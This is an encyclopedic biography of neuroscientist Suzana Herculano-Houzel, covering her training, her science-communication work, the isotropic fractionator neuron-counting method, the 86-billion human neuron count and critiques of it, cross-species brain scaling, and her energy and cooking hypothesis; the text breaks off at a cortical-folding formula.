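# Suzana Herculano-Houzel: Scientific Career and Public Work

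## Training abroad and a return to Rio as a science communicator, 1989–2003

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, born in Rio de Janeiro in 1972, is a Brazilian neuroscientist and science writer who works at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. She is known mainly for an inexpensive method of counting the neurons (the cells that carry and process signals in the nervous system) in a whole brain. She published it in 2005 with Roberto Lent of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and used it to estimate that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Textbooks had long given the number as 100 billion.

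### From genetics to the visual cortex

She studied biology, specialising in genetics, at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) from 1989 to 1992. She then went to Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio, planning to continue in molecular genetics. Her undergraduate courses had included nothing on the brain. "I went to grad school not knowing we had brains," she later joked to Blanding in *Brainiac*, a Vanderbilt profile. A classmate suggested that she look into neuroscience, and she changed fields.

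She then earned her master's degree in 1995 under the neurobiologist Story Landis. UFRJ's *Suzana Carvalho Herculano Houzel*, the university's record of her degrees and publications, lists a 1993 conference paper from that work on the nerves that supply the sweat glands of rats. It was about whether those nerve cells keep their neurotransmitter, the chemical they use to signal to the gland, after their fibres are cut.

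Herculano-Houzel did her doctorate in Europe, but accounts differ on its date and on whether her time in Frankfurt was part of it. According to the UFRJ record, she did the doctorate at the Université Pierre et Marie Curie (Paris VI) from 1995 to 1998, then spent a postdoctoral year at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt from 1998 to 1999. The biographical page *Suzana Herculano-Houzel* dates the doctorate to 1999 and counts Frankfurt as part of it, with Yves Frégnac as her supervisor in Paris and Wolf Singer in Frankfurt. Vanderbilt University's notice of her appointment also lists Frankfurt among the places where she trained before she had the degree.

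Her conference papers help with the second disagreement. From 1996 on, nearly all of them concern the timing of nerve signals in the cat's visual system, the main research subject of Singer's laboratory. She was therefore almost certainly doing the Frankfurt work as a doctoral student, and the postdoctoral year looks like a continuation of it. The record does not settle whether her degree dates from 1998 or 1999. She may have finished the thesis in 1998 and received the diploma in 1999, which would explain both dates, but that is a guess.

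She worked on an old problem in the study of vision, which is how the brain groups its responses to the same object. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the mammalian brain, is involved in perception, planning and flexible behaviour. Each neuron in its visual part responds to a small patch of the scene and to some feature of it, such as an edge at a particular angle. A passing bus excites many of these neurons, scattered across the cortex, and so does the house behind it, so the brain needs a way to keep the two sets of responses apart. One proposal, closely associated with Singer, was that neurons responding to the same object fire together, to within a few thousandths of a second, while neurons responding to different objects do not.

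If that is right, synchronized firing should come and go with the state of the brain, as seeing does. Her main paper from these years, *Precisely Synchronized Oscillatory Firing Patterns Require Electroencephalographic Activation* (1999), tested this in anaesthetised cats. She and her colleagues recorded from two visual areas of the cortex while tracking the state of the brain with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the summed electrical activity of large numbers of cells. They considered the brain activated when the EEG showed few slow waves and many fast ones, in the "gamma" range of 20 to 70 cycles per second. Some changes of state were spontaneous, and the experimenters produced others by passing current into the reticular formation, a region of the brainstem. Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun had found by accident that stimulating this region shifts the EEG of an anaesthetised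 cat from large slow waves to the fast activity of an alert animal, as *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG* recounts.

At low activation, the neurons responded strongly to stimuli in front of the cat's eyes but did not fire in precise synchrony. At intermediate levels, they began to fire together at 70 to 105 cycles per second, which the team attributed to rhythmic input from the retina through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. At higher levels, a slower rhythm of 20 to 65 cycles per second appeared, which the team attributed to connections within the cortex. This rhythm became stronger and slower as activation rose. The neurons did not consistently fire more as they synchronized, so the synchrony was not just a by-product of a more excited cortex.

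The result fits the timing hypothesis but falls well short of proving it. An anaesthetised cat cannot show what it perceives, and a signal that accompanies the activated state may not be the one that does the binding. *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, a 2021 review, notes that the moving bars and gratings used in early experiments tend to produce synchrony and rhythmic firing together, and that many researchers came to treat the two as the same thing. Her paper measured them separately, but they also rose together in the 20-to-65-cycle range.

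The other papers from this period belong to the same research programme. Several concern whether neurons can leave one synchronized group and join another, and whether such groupings change with use. She also wrote a historical article on Yves Delage, a French zoologist who in 1919 had already described an idea as a set of neurons that are active together and leave a trace in the connections between them.

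None of this involved counting cells.

### The museum, the website and the survey

In 1999 she returned to Rio. According to Blanding, she had tired of ever narrower specialisation and found a job as a science educator at the Museu da Vida (Museum of Life), the science museum of the Oswaldo Cruz Foundation, a public-health research institute. By 2000 she was presenting the museum's work at conferences. One talk described an interactive exhibition on the senses, and another was titled, in rough translation, "Hands on the brain! The public plays neuroscientist at the Museu da Vida".

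She also began writing a monthly website, *O Cérebro Nosso de Cada Dia* ("Our Daily Brain"), which explained new findings through ordinary experiences, such as forgetting where the parking ticket is or recovering a train of thought by returning to the room where it was lost. A book of the same name followed in 2002, and a second, on the brain and pleasure, in 2003. She told Blanding that people in Brazil had little idea what science was about, and she hoped that if she made it accessible and fun, they might press the government to pay for more of it.

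She also studied popular science itself. In 2001 she reported on what visitors to her site looked for and what popular magazines published about the brain. Her largest project of this kind was a survey, published in *The Neuroscientist* as *Do you know your brain?* (2002). In it, 2,158 members of the public in Rio de Janeiro and 35 senior neuroscientists marked each of 95 assertions about the brain "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The assertions covered topics such as the relation between mind and brain, the senses, learning and memory.

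Schooling was associated with the biggest improvement in the public's answers, followed by reading popular science magazines and then newspapers. She took this as an argument for science communication, which is reasonable but not conclusive, since people who already know something about the brain may be the ones who buy the magazines. In the abstract, the word "correct" is in quotation marks when applied to answers, a sensible caution for a questionnaire that includes the relation between mind and brain.

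The result she has repeated most often is that 60% of college-educated respondents accepted the false claim that people use only 10% of their brains. She gave that figure in a BrainFacts interview, *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* (2018), where she also said that 80% agreed that there is no consciousness without a brain. "We use 100 percent of the brain, 100 percent of the time," she told Blanding, who traces the 10% myth back at least as far as Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People* (1936).

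The 60% figure covers only the college-educated respondents, not all 2,158. In the interview, Herculano-Houzel described the respondents as visitors to the museum. They were presumably more curious about science than their neighbours, so the figure is a poor guide to Rio as a whole and a worse one to Brazil. Blanding dates the survey to 2002, the year it was published, but Herculano-Houzel was already presenting results in 2000.

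Herculano-Houzel's popular work earned her an honourable mention in the 2004 José Reis Prize, an annual science communication award from CNPq, Brazil's national research council. The jury gives honourable mentions only by unanimous vote. Some biographies mistakenly credit her with the prize itself, either in 2003, as on Bokförlaget Stolpe's author page, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel*, or in 2004. According to CNPq's history of the award, *40 Anos do Prêmio José Reis* (2018), the 2003 prize was reserved for institutions and went to the Fundação Zoobotânica do Rio Grande do Sul. The 2004 prize went to the physicist Vanderlei Bagnato, as Pesquisa FAPESP (2004) also reported that July.

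### Where the 100 billion came from

The 10% claim bothered her enough that she looked for its source, and she found one candidate in textbooks. They commonly gave the human brain 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support, insulate or supply neurons. On those figures, neurons make up about 9% of the brain's cells. Neuroscientists had paid more attention to neurons because their electrical activity matches up well with what the brain does. A reader who thought only neurons were responsible for thinking could easily conclude that only a tenth of the brain was at work.

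She offered this as a possibility and has said that she still does not know where the myth began. The ratio may have helped keep the myth alive and made it seem scientific, but the dates make it very unlikely that the ratio started it. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review that she later wrote with von Bartheld and Bahney, puts the duration of the belief in a trillion glial cells at about half a century, which means it began around the 1960s. Carnegie's book is some thirty years older.

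During the search, she also could not find the source of the textbook figures. She asked several prominent neuroscientists where the figure of 100 billion neurons came from, and they knew the number but could not name its origin. She told BrainFacts it was a game of telephone in which "everybody thought that everybody else had already figured this out". Lent, who soon became her collaborator, had published a neuroscience textbook called *Cem Bilhões de Neurônios* ("One Hundred Billion Neurons").

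Earlier estimates had varied widely. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) draws on the 2016 review to give 3 billion neurons for the first estimate, in 1895, and a trillion for one from 1981. Around 1991, 100 billion became the standard figure. Goriely, a mathematician, finds no clear study behind it and takes its roundness as a sign that nobody had measured it. According to Blanding, however, the number seems to have been an order-of-magnitude estimate, scaled up from counts in parts of the brain.

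A better number was missing because the standard technique, stereology, was poorly suited to whole brains. It estimates cell numbers from counts in systematically sampled thin sections of tissue, which works well in a small structure where the cells are evenly spread. In a whole brain, density can change from one millimetre to the next. The cortex makes up more than 80% of the human brain's mass (Herculano-Houzel, 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*), yet most of the neurons are in the cerebellum, the densely packed structure at the back. Herculano-Houzel compared sampling such an organ to running an opinion poll without knowing where the people live, which produces a number but no way to tell whom it represents. Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014), in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, describe many older counts as biased by their methods and very slow to carry out, and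 date the better techniques only to the preceding twenty or thirty years.

Her account of a question that nobody had ever tried to answer is slightly oversimplified. The 2016 review re-examined the original evidence and concluded that studies of brain tissue had always supported a ratio of about one glial cell per neuron across the whole brain, with between 40 and 130 billion glial cells in total. Researchers had therefore counted cells in at least parts of the brain, and their glial counts had contradicted the textbooks for decades. The field had neither a reliable total for the whole brain nor much interest in checking the accepted one.

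She joined the faculty at UFRJ in 2002. The following year she presented a conference paper on the cellular composition of the rat brain, a new subject for her.

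## Counting neurons by dissolving the brain, 2004–2009

Stereology estimates the number of cells in a structure from a small, known fraction of its tissue. Researchers slice the structure, count the cells inside tiny boxes spaced evenly through the slices, and divide the count by the fraction of the tissue the boxes cover. If the boxes cover one ten-thousandth of the tissue and contain 500 cells, the structure has about 5 million. A modest number of boxes is enough where cells are evenly distributed, but cells are unevenly distributed across a whole brain, so researchers have to either trace the borders of each region and sample it separately or count the cells in an enormous number of boxes.

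Counting the cells in even one region takes a lot of work. For *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* (2014), Miller, Balaram and colleagues used 640 sampling sites to count the cells and neurons in the primary visual cortex of one chimpanzee hemisphere. Slicing also distorts the tissue, which can bias the count.

### From DNA to nuclei

Herculano-Houzel also asked Lent, whose textbook she had helped with, about the 100 billion. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Numbers under review* (2012), he replied that the figure was in every book. UFRJ had just hired her, and she told him that she had a "bold and half crazy" idea for counting neurons but no laboratory. He invited her to work in his laboratory.

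The idea came from 1970s papers in which researchers dissolved brains to measure the DNA in them. Since each cell nucleus holds a known amount of DNA, the total gives an estimate of the number of cells. This method cannot distinguish neurons from glia, because their DNA is the same. Verkhratsky and Butt (2018), in *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Glial Numbers Legend*, record Herculano-Houzel's reaction as "don't count DNA, count nuclei!" Intact nuclei still carry proteins that differ between cell types, so a stain can identify the neurons.

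Getting the nuclei out whole was difficult. Detergent dissolves a cell's fatty outer membrane, and Herculano-Houzel expected the nucleus, which is richer in protein, to survive, but it dissolved too. She next froze brains in liquid nitrogen and put them in a blender, but they only cracked. "I had pieces of brain all over the lab," she told Blanding. She then tried soaking the tissue in formaldehyde before using the detergent. The formaldehyde linked proteins to one another, which toughened the nuclei enough to survive while the outer membranes still dissolved. The resulting liquid looks like unfiltered apple juice.

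### The count, step by step

Herculano-Houzel and Lent named the method the isotropic fractionator. "Isotropic" means the same in every direction, which is true of a well-mixed liquid and very untrue of a brain. Herculano-Houzel (2014), in *The Isotropic Fractionator*, sets out the procedure:

1. Fix the brain in paraformaldehyde, a solid form of formaldehyde dissolved for the purpose, ideally for two to four weeks.
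2. Dissect out the parts of interest and weigh them. A careless cut here puts one part's cells into another part's total.
3. Grind each part by hand in a glass tube of detergent solution for 10 to 30 minutes, until no specks show against the light. Rinse the piston and the walls into the tube, since any nuclei left on the glass drop out of the count.
4. Add DAPI, a dye that binds to DNA and glows blue under ultraviolet light. It marks every nucleus, whatever the type of cell. Top up the liquid to a volume that can be read precisely.
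5. Turn the tube over 10 to 20 times, draw four samples at once, and count the nuclei in 0.0001 millilitres of each under a microscope. The average, multiplied by 10,000, gives the nuclei per millilitre. Multiply by the total volume for the number of cells.
6. Treat another small sample with an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most kinds of neuron. Examine at least 500 nuclei and work out the share that carry it. That share of the total is the number of neurons, and subtraction gives the number of other cells.

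The procedure assumes that every brain cell has exactly one nucleus.

The first brains were those of rats. The 2005 paper put the adult rat brain at about 330 million cells, 200 million of them neurons. To see how such a figure arises, suppose that the suspension fills 100 millilitres and that the four samples contain 310, 322, 338 and 350 nuclei, an average of 330. (The volume and the counts are illustrative.) Then:

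330 × 10,000 = 3.3 million nuclei per millilitre

3.3 million × 100 = 330 million cells

If 303 of 500 nuclei carry NeuN, the share is 60.6%, and:

0.606 × 330 million = 200 million neurons

The four samples together make up only four millionths of the liquid, which is enough if the liquid is well mixed. When nuclei are scattered at random, the typical error in a count is about the square root of the count, so a count of 1,320 nuclei is off by about 36, or just under 3%. The NeuN share, based on 500 nuclei, adds an error of about 3.6%. Together, these errors make the neuron count uncertain by roughly 4.5%, or 9 million neurons. The protocol requires at least 50 to 60 nuclei in each sample because a count of 50 has a random error of 14%, just under the 15% variation allowed between samples.

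About 70% of the rat's neurons were in the cerebellum and only 15% in the cortex, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, which rounds the total down to 300 million cells. Glial cells were not the majority, because neurons would have outnumbered them even if all 130 million non-neuronal cells had been glia.

### Who devised the method

Lent co-authored the 2005 paper, and Pesquisa FAPESP says he and Herculano-Houzel created the technique together. But in the magazine's detailed account, she had the idea and found the way to keep the nuclei intact, while he provided the laboratory. Blanding's profile describes the technique's development without mentioning Lent.

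Herculano-Houzel's account is closer to Blanding's. In her 2014 protocol, she thanks Lent for "encouraging and supporting the creation of this method", which describes him as a backer rather than a co-inventor. But she has not been entirely consistent, because in the main text she writes that "we created" the method and cites the joint paper. The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ over whether running the laboratory and working on the paper make Lent an inventor, and neither settles that question.

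Others had counted nuclei in ground-up brain before them. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, a more recent cell-counting study, traces the approach to the 1950s. Miller and colleagues call the older version "direct enumeration" and describe the isotropic fractionator as direct enumeration combined with antibody staining. Verkhratsky and Butt likewise credit Herculano-Houzel with greatly improving an existing technique. Without the NeuN step, the method would have given the total number of cells but not how many were neurons.

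### Four human brains

The procedure for counting neurons in rodent brains failed on human tissue. Frederico Azevedo, a biologist whom Herculano-Houzel and Lent supervised, spent months finding out why. Neurons left too long in the preservative would no longer take the stain. For *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009) therefore fixed the tissue for less than 48 hours.

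The brains came from a brain bank at the University of São Paulo and had belonged to men aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 who had died of non-neurological causes and had shown no cognitive impairment. The team separated each brain into the cerebellum, the cerebral cortex with the white matter beneath it, and everything else. They left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because it had not been cut at the same level in every autopsy. A single sample takes minutes to count, but a whole human brain took four to six weeks.

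The four brains had an average of 86.1 billion neurons (with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion across the brains) and 84.6 billion other cells.

| Part of the brain | Share of mass | Neurons (billions) | Other cells (billions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cerebral cortex, with white matter | 82% | 16.3 | 60.8 |
| Cerebellum | 10% | 69.0 | 16.0 |
| Remaining parts, without the medulla | 8% | 0.7 | 7.7 |
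| Total | 100% | 86.1 | 84.6 |

The cerebellum thus had four-fifths of the brain's neurons in a tenth of its tissue. It had about 34 times as many neurons per gram as the cortex and its white matter.

The count also refuted the claim that glial cells outnumber neurons ten to one. Azevedo and colleagues point out that for this ratio to hold across the brain, nearly a trillion glial cells would have to lie outside the cortex and cerebellum. They found 8.4 billion cells of all kinds in those remaining regions. The true ratio of glia to neurons is below one to one, because the non-neuronal cells in the count include those of the blood vessels. Verkhratsky and Butt give about 60 billion glia to about 80 billion neurons, or three for every four.

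Some parts of the brain do have many more glia than neurons. An earlier study had found 17 glia per neuron in the thalamus, and in the 2009 count the parts outside the cortex and cerebellum had about 11 non-neuronal cells per neuron. In *You Do Not Mess with the Glia* (2018), Herculano-Houzel and Dos Santos think that people applied ratios from a few such structures to the whole brain. Pesquisa FAPESP attributes the claim to a 1979 statement by the neurobiologist David Hubel, but Verkhratsky and Butt cite a version from 1967, so Hubel can only have helped spread it. Verkhratsky and Butt admit that they repeated the claim in a 2007 textbook.

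### Testing the count

NeuN is absent from some neurons, including the Purkinje cells (the large output neurons of the cerebellum) and neurons in the inferior olive of the brainstem. The method counts these as non-neuronal, so its neuron totals are slightly too low. Azevedo and colleagues put a limit on the error outside the cortex and cerebellum. Even if every cell there were a neuron, the brain's total would rise only to about 94 billion, and much of that tissue is nerve fibre with few neurons. The limit does not cover the Purkinje cells, but there are too few of them to make a meaningful difference to the cerebellum's count of 69 billion neurons.

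A more serious worry, raised by critics of direct enumeration, was that grinding might destroy some nuclei. Careful sampling cannot detect nuclei that burst before the count, so the best check is to count similar tissue by another method. Miller and colleagues did this with the brain of a 53-year-old chimpanzee. They divided the primary visual cortex of the right hemisphere into 61 pieces, dissolved them, and counted the nuclei both by eye and with a flow cytometer, a machine that counts stained particles as they pass a laser. They used stereology on the left hemisphere.

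| Method | All cells (millions) | Neurons (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Isotropic fractionator, by eye | 998 | 652 |
| Isotropic fractionator, flow cytometer | 1,016 | 665 |
| Stereology | 961 | 695 |

Stereology gave about 4% fewer cells and 7% more neurons than the count by eye. If grinding had destroyed a large share of the nuclei, the dissolved hemisphere should have had a much lower total cell count, and it did not. Its lower neuron count might mean that the method misses a few neurons, or the two hemispheres might have differed, and one animal is not enough to tell which.

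Herculano-Houzel described this comparison and another from the same year as the work of "two independent groups". This overstates the independence of the chimpanzee study, whose senior author, Jon Kaas of Vanderbilt, had been working with her since 2006. She thanks him for his support in the same protocol. Their collaboration is no reason to doubt the counts, and the person using the cytometer did not know the manual results.

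For the human brain, the total could only be compared with earlier counts of separate parts, which ranged from 3 to 26 billion neurons for the cortex and were 70 or 101 billion for the cerebellum. Azevedo and colleagues call their total compatible with the stereological work. This is fair but a weak test, since the earlier figures allowed a total between 75 and 125 billion. Their count of 16 billion for the cortex is also below the two highest earlier ranges, 19 to 23 billion and 21 to 26 billion.

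### How much four brains can show

Goriely leaves the method alone and asks what anyone can conclude from so few brains. The 2009 paper gives the average, the standard deviation, and the lowest and highest counts, which is enough to work out all four: 78.8, 79.7, 90.3 and 95.4 billion. From these he calculates a 95% confidence interval for the average in the population the men came from. The formula is:

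average ± *t* × (standard deviation ÷ √number of brains)

The multiplier *t* allows for the fact that a small sample gives a poor idea of the true spread. It is close to 2 for a large sample and 3.182 for a sample of four. For the four men, in billions:

86.1 ± 3.182 × (8.1 ÷ √4) = 86.1 ± 12.9

The average could therefore plausibly lie between 73 and 99 billion, so the men's brains alone only just rule out the old textbook figure of 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel likes to say that the difference between 86 and 100 billion is slightly more than a whole baboon brain, but it is barely larger than the margin of error.

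Lent's group later used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84, and published the results in 2013. They averaged 67.3 billion neurons:

67.3 ± 2.776 × (4.6 ÷ √5) = 67.3 ± 5.7

Goriely gives this interval as 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely touch, and the highest count among the women, 72 billion, is well below the lowest among the men. The difference between the averages is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from chance in which brains were chosen, unless neuron counts vary much more between people than they did in either sample.

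In 2015 Herculano-Houzel and three colleagues offered roughly that explanation, writing that biological variation might account for differences of 25% or more in small human samples. Goriely rejects this because they gave no reason for the figure and because variation that large should also have appeared within each group, where the standard deviations were only 9% and 7% of the average. He is right about the samples, but he goes too far in saying that the 25% has no rationale. The 2009 paper had already cited a stereological study in which the number of cortical neurons varied by more than 50% among people of the same sex.

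The narrow spread among the men is also questionable. Azevedo and colleagues say they included the 71-year-old because his brain had a similar number of cells to the others and slightly more neurons. Choosing a brain because its count agrees with the rest makes a sample look more uniform than the population, so the true interval may well be wider than Goriely's.

The oldest man had no shortage of neurons, which makes age a weaker explanation for the gap. Brain size might account for some of it. The men's brains averaged 1,509 grams and the women's 1,291, and scaling the women's count up in proportion would bring it to almost 79 billion. But among the women, the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and one of the heaviest had the fewest. Goriely knows of no evidence that men's and women's brains of the same weight differ in neuron count. The remaining possibility is that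 the two studies differed in some unnoticed way, such as where the researchers made their cuts or how long after death they fixed the tissue.

Lent sent Goriely his data. Goriely writes that his repeated requests to the corresponding author of the 2009 paper, who was Herculano-Houzel, went unanswered.

Lent himself was cautious from early on. He told Pesquisa FAPESP in 2012 that the four brains could not represent the whole species, and wondered whether 20-year-olds might have 100 billion neurons and lose some later. He had already added a question mark to the title of his textbook, whose second edition came out in 2010 as *Cem Bilhões de Neurônios?*

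## What the counts said about human brains, 2006–2016

An error of 10 or 15% in the human count is a problem for a textbook, but it matters little in comparisons between species whose neuron numbers differ a thousandfold. Those comparisons became Herculano-Houzel's main work after 2005. She began with rodents, from the mouse to the capybara, and found that bigger brains had more neurons but at a lower density.

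Jon Kaas heard her present these results at a conference and invited her to Vanderbilt in January 2006 to try the method on primates. According to Blanding, they had only three species at first. Their 2007 paper covered six. The pattern was different in primates, whose neuronal density, the number of neurons per milligram of tissue, stayed nearly the same from the smallest brain to the largest. She told Blanding that she had been "a nobody, an outsider," and Kaas also introduced her to other researchers and pushed her to publish.

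### Two scaling rules

Herculano-Houzel describes each pattern with a scaling rule, a mathematical relation between the number of neurons and the mass of a brain or brain part within a group of species:

mass = *c* × (number of neurons)^*a*

The constant *c* sets the starting point for the group, and the exponent *a* sets how fast mass grows. If *a* is 1, doubling the neurons doubles the mass and density stays the same. If *a* is larger, mass grows faster than the number of neurons and density falls. Herculano-Houzel gave these exponents in her 2009 review:

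| | Rodents | Insectivores (shrews and moles) | Primates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole brain | 1.550 | 1.016 | 1.056 |
| Cerebral cortex | 1.744 | 1.520 | 1.077 |
| Cerebellum | 1.372 | 1.028 | 0.990 |

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times as heavy (10^1.55) and has 72% fewer neurons per gram. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons as another is only 11 times as heavy and has 12% fewer neurons per gram.

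The likely reason is the size of the neurons, including their branches and long fibres. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compares brain tissue to a bowl of peaches, in which counting the stones gives the number of peaches, and fewer peaches fit if they are larger. The density of non-neuronal cells hardly varies between species, so a low density of neurons implies large neurons.

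The difference is clear in animals with brains of similar size. The capybara's brain weighs 75 grams and has 1.6 billion neurons, while the capuchin monkey's weighs 52 grams and has 3.7 billion. The monkey's cortex has nearly four times as many neurons as the capybara's.

Primates share a low whole-brain exponent with insectivores, but their cortex sets them apart. In a larger sample of 41 species, the 2014 comparison found a cortical exponent of 1.087 for primates and 1.688 for all the other groups combined, which ranged from rodents to antelopes. Describing primate cortical density as "nearly constant" is also a slight simplification, since in this sample it fell by about 29% for each tenfold increase in neurons, compared with about 80% in the other groups.

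These rules come from fitting lines to species averages, and related species are not independent data points. Herculano-Houzel chose not to correct for this because she wanted to know how many neurons a brain of a given size contains, however it came to be that size. Her choice is reasonable for description, but it makes the rules a weaker basis for prediction, particularly with only six primates. Her group later added five more primate species, which fitted the same rule.

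### The human brain as a test

The 2007 paper used the two rules to predict the weight of a brain with 100 billion neurons, then the accepted human number. The rodent rule gave a brain of more than 45 kilograms in a body of 109 tons, according to the abstract quoted by Bownds (2007). The primate rule gave a brain of 1.45 kilograms in a body of 73 kilograms.

The capybara shows where the first figure comes from. A brain with 100 billion neurons has 62.5 times as many as a capybara's, so by the rodent rule:

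62.5^1.55 × 75 grams ≈ 607 × 75 grams ≈ 45.6 kilograms

The same calculation, starting from the capuchin and using the primate exponent, gives about 1.7 kilograms. This is slightly above the published figure because the capuchin does not lie exactly on the fitted line.

A human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, so the primate rule had already passed a rough test two years before the human count. Azevedo and colleagues then compared their four brains with the numbers the rule gives for primate tissue of the same mass:

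| | Expected neurons (billions) | Counted (billions) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole brain | 93.8 | 86.1 | −8% |
| Cerebral cortex | 22.4 | 16.3 | −27% |
| Cerebellum | 77.9 | 69.0 | −11% |

Herculano-Houzel calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain because it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, and about seven times as many as expected for a rodent brain of its size. The match is weakest in the cortex, where humans have more than a quarter fewer neurons than predicted. Azevedo and colleagues note that other primates deviate from the predictions by similar amounts. The shortfall is also evidence against the idea that humans have extra cortical neurons for their brain size.

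The older case for human uniqueness rested on the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain mass with the mass expected for its body. Humans score between 7 and 8, the highest of any mammal. But capuchins score well above gorillas, which do better on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel found that, among the primates in her sample, the human brain was only about 10% heavier than expected for the body. She suggested that the great apes, rather than humans, are the exception, with unusually large bodies for their brains.

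Brains with equal numbers of neurons can still be organised differently. Walløe and colleagues agree that the human neocortex (nearly all of the cerebral cortex) is as large as the trend among primates predicts. But they cite old measurements by Korbinian Brodmann in which the prefrontal area takes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel writes in her review that modern measurements have overturned the idea of an enlarged prefrontal cortex. Her own counts could not settle this, because at that stage they covered only the cortex as a whole.

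### The elephant

If the number of neurons explains human abilities, animals with larger brains than humans must have fewer neurons, at least in the brain regions responsible for those abilities. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested this in *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), using the brain of an adult male African elephant from an authorised cull in Zimbabwe. They cut the right half into 381 pieces, counted the cells in each, and doubled the totals.

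| | African elephant (billions of neurons) | Human (billions of neurons) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cerebral cortex | 5.6 | 16.3 |
| Cerebellum | 250.7 | 69.0 |
| Rest of the brain | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total | 257.0 | 86.1 |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. Its cortex weighs more than twice as much as the human cortex but has about a third as many neurons. Most mammals have around four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, while the elephant has 45. The team suspects the trunk explains this ratio, since it is highly sensitive and has no bones or joints to limit its movement.

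Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than in the whole brain, is the simplest explanation for human cognitive ability. She had earlier proposed that the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum was the best correlate of cognition, but they abandoned that measure because elephants have far more neurons in those two regions than humans do. She had also speculated in 2009 that elephants might have fewer neurons than humans overall, but they turned out to have more in total, though fewer in the cortex.

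Narrowing a hypothesis after a surprising result is legitimate, but that result is not independent evidence for the narrower version. Comparing elephants with humans also cannot show whether the number of cortical neurons matters or how closely they are packed, because human cortical grey matter has about six times as many neurons per milligram as the elephant's. The broader ranking is more helpful. With 5.6 billion cortical neurons, the elephant falls between baboons, with about 3 billion, and the great apes, with an estimated 8 or 9 billion, which is a plausible place for an animal that cooperates and can recognise itself in a mirror.

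### Food and cooking

Gorillas can be three times our size but have brains a third as large as ours, which is odd if human brains follow the ordinary primate rule. Herculano-Houzel explained this in terms of energy. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), she found that glucose use per neuron is nearly constant across species, so a brain's energy use can be estimated at about 6 kilocalories a day for each billion neurons.

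Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) added two more inputs in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. They calculated the body's energy needs from Kleiber's law, a standard formula for the energy a resting animal uses, as 70 × (body mass in kilograms)^0.75 kilocalories a day. They estimated energy intake from the feeding times of 11 primate species, as 25.352 × (body mass)^0.526 kilocalories per hour of feeding. Intake therefore rises more slowly with body size than the body's needs do, so a large animal runs short of time to feed.

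For a 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons, the sum is:

Body: 70 × 70^0.75 ≈ 1,694 kilocalories a day

Brain: 86 × 6 = 516 kilocalories a day

Intake: 25.352 × 70^0.526 ≈ 237 kilocalories an hour

Feeding time: (1,694 + 516) ÷ 237 ≈ 9.3 hours a day

Gorillas spend almost eight hours a day feeding on average, and reach about ten only in extreme conditions. The paper therefore treats eight hours as the practical limit for a raw diet. It estimates that early human relatives with 30 to 40 billion neurons needed a little over seven hours, while *Homo erectus*, with 62 billion, needed more than eight. It proposes that cooking overcame this limit by making food quicker to chew and increasing the energy the body gets from it.

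The anthropologist Richard Wrangham had argued since the 1990s that cooking made large human brains possible. He told Blanding that he had shown how much chewing time cooking saves, but had not made the connection that people on raw food would lack the hours to fuel their brains. He said in National Geographic's *Why don't apes have bigger brains?* that the calculations looked reasonable but left out the types of food primates eat.

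Karin Isler, who studies brain evolution at the University of Zurich, objected that the argument rests mainly on the gorilla, because the females of the other great apes are smaller than women. Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take longer to yield the same energy as other foods, so she thought their diet alone might explain their small brains. A shift to meat and fat could have supplied the energy for bigger brains without cooking. Wrangham doubts that raw animal food would have been enough, but he agreed that researchers needed to measure how fast primates can digest it.

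The calculation is also less decisive than "more than nine hours" suggests. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel did not measure hourly intake but derived it by dividing each species' resting energy need by its feeding time. They point out that active animals need more than the resting rate, but using that rate makes the hourly intake too low as well as the energy need, so it does not make their estimate of feeding time conservative. If real needs are 1.5 times the resting rate, the body's need and the hourly intake both rise by half, the brain's need stays the same, and the estimate drops from 9.3 hours to 8.6. The model also gives 8.8 hours for gorillas, an hour more than the observed figure used to build it. It is good evidence that a large body and a large brain compete for energy, but the margin by which humans exceed the limit is about the size of the model's errors.

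*Homo erectus* appeared nearly two million years ago, but the oldest widely accepted traces of fire inside an occupied cave, at Wonderwerk in South Africa, are about a million years old. Signs of regular fire use become common only in the last 400,000 years or so. Small open-air fires rarely leave traces, so earlier cooking is possible. The energy model cannot establish that it happened, because it shows only that some richer diet would have helped.

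### Why the cortex folds

The elephant's cortex is more folded than ours despite having far fewer neurons, which counts against the idea that cortices fold to make room for more neurons. Herculano-Houzel and Bruno Mota, a physicist, proposed a physical explanation in *Science* in *Cortical folding scales universally with surface area and thickness* (2015). Their formula is:

*A* × √*T* = *k* × *E*^1.25

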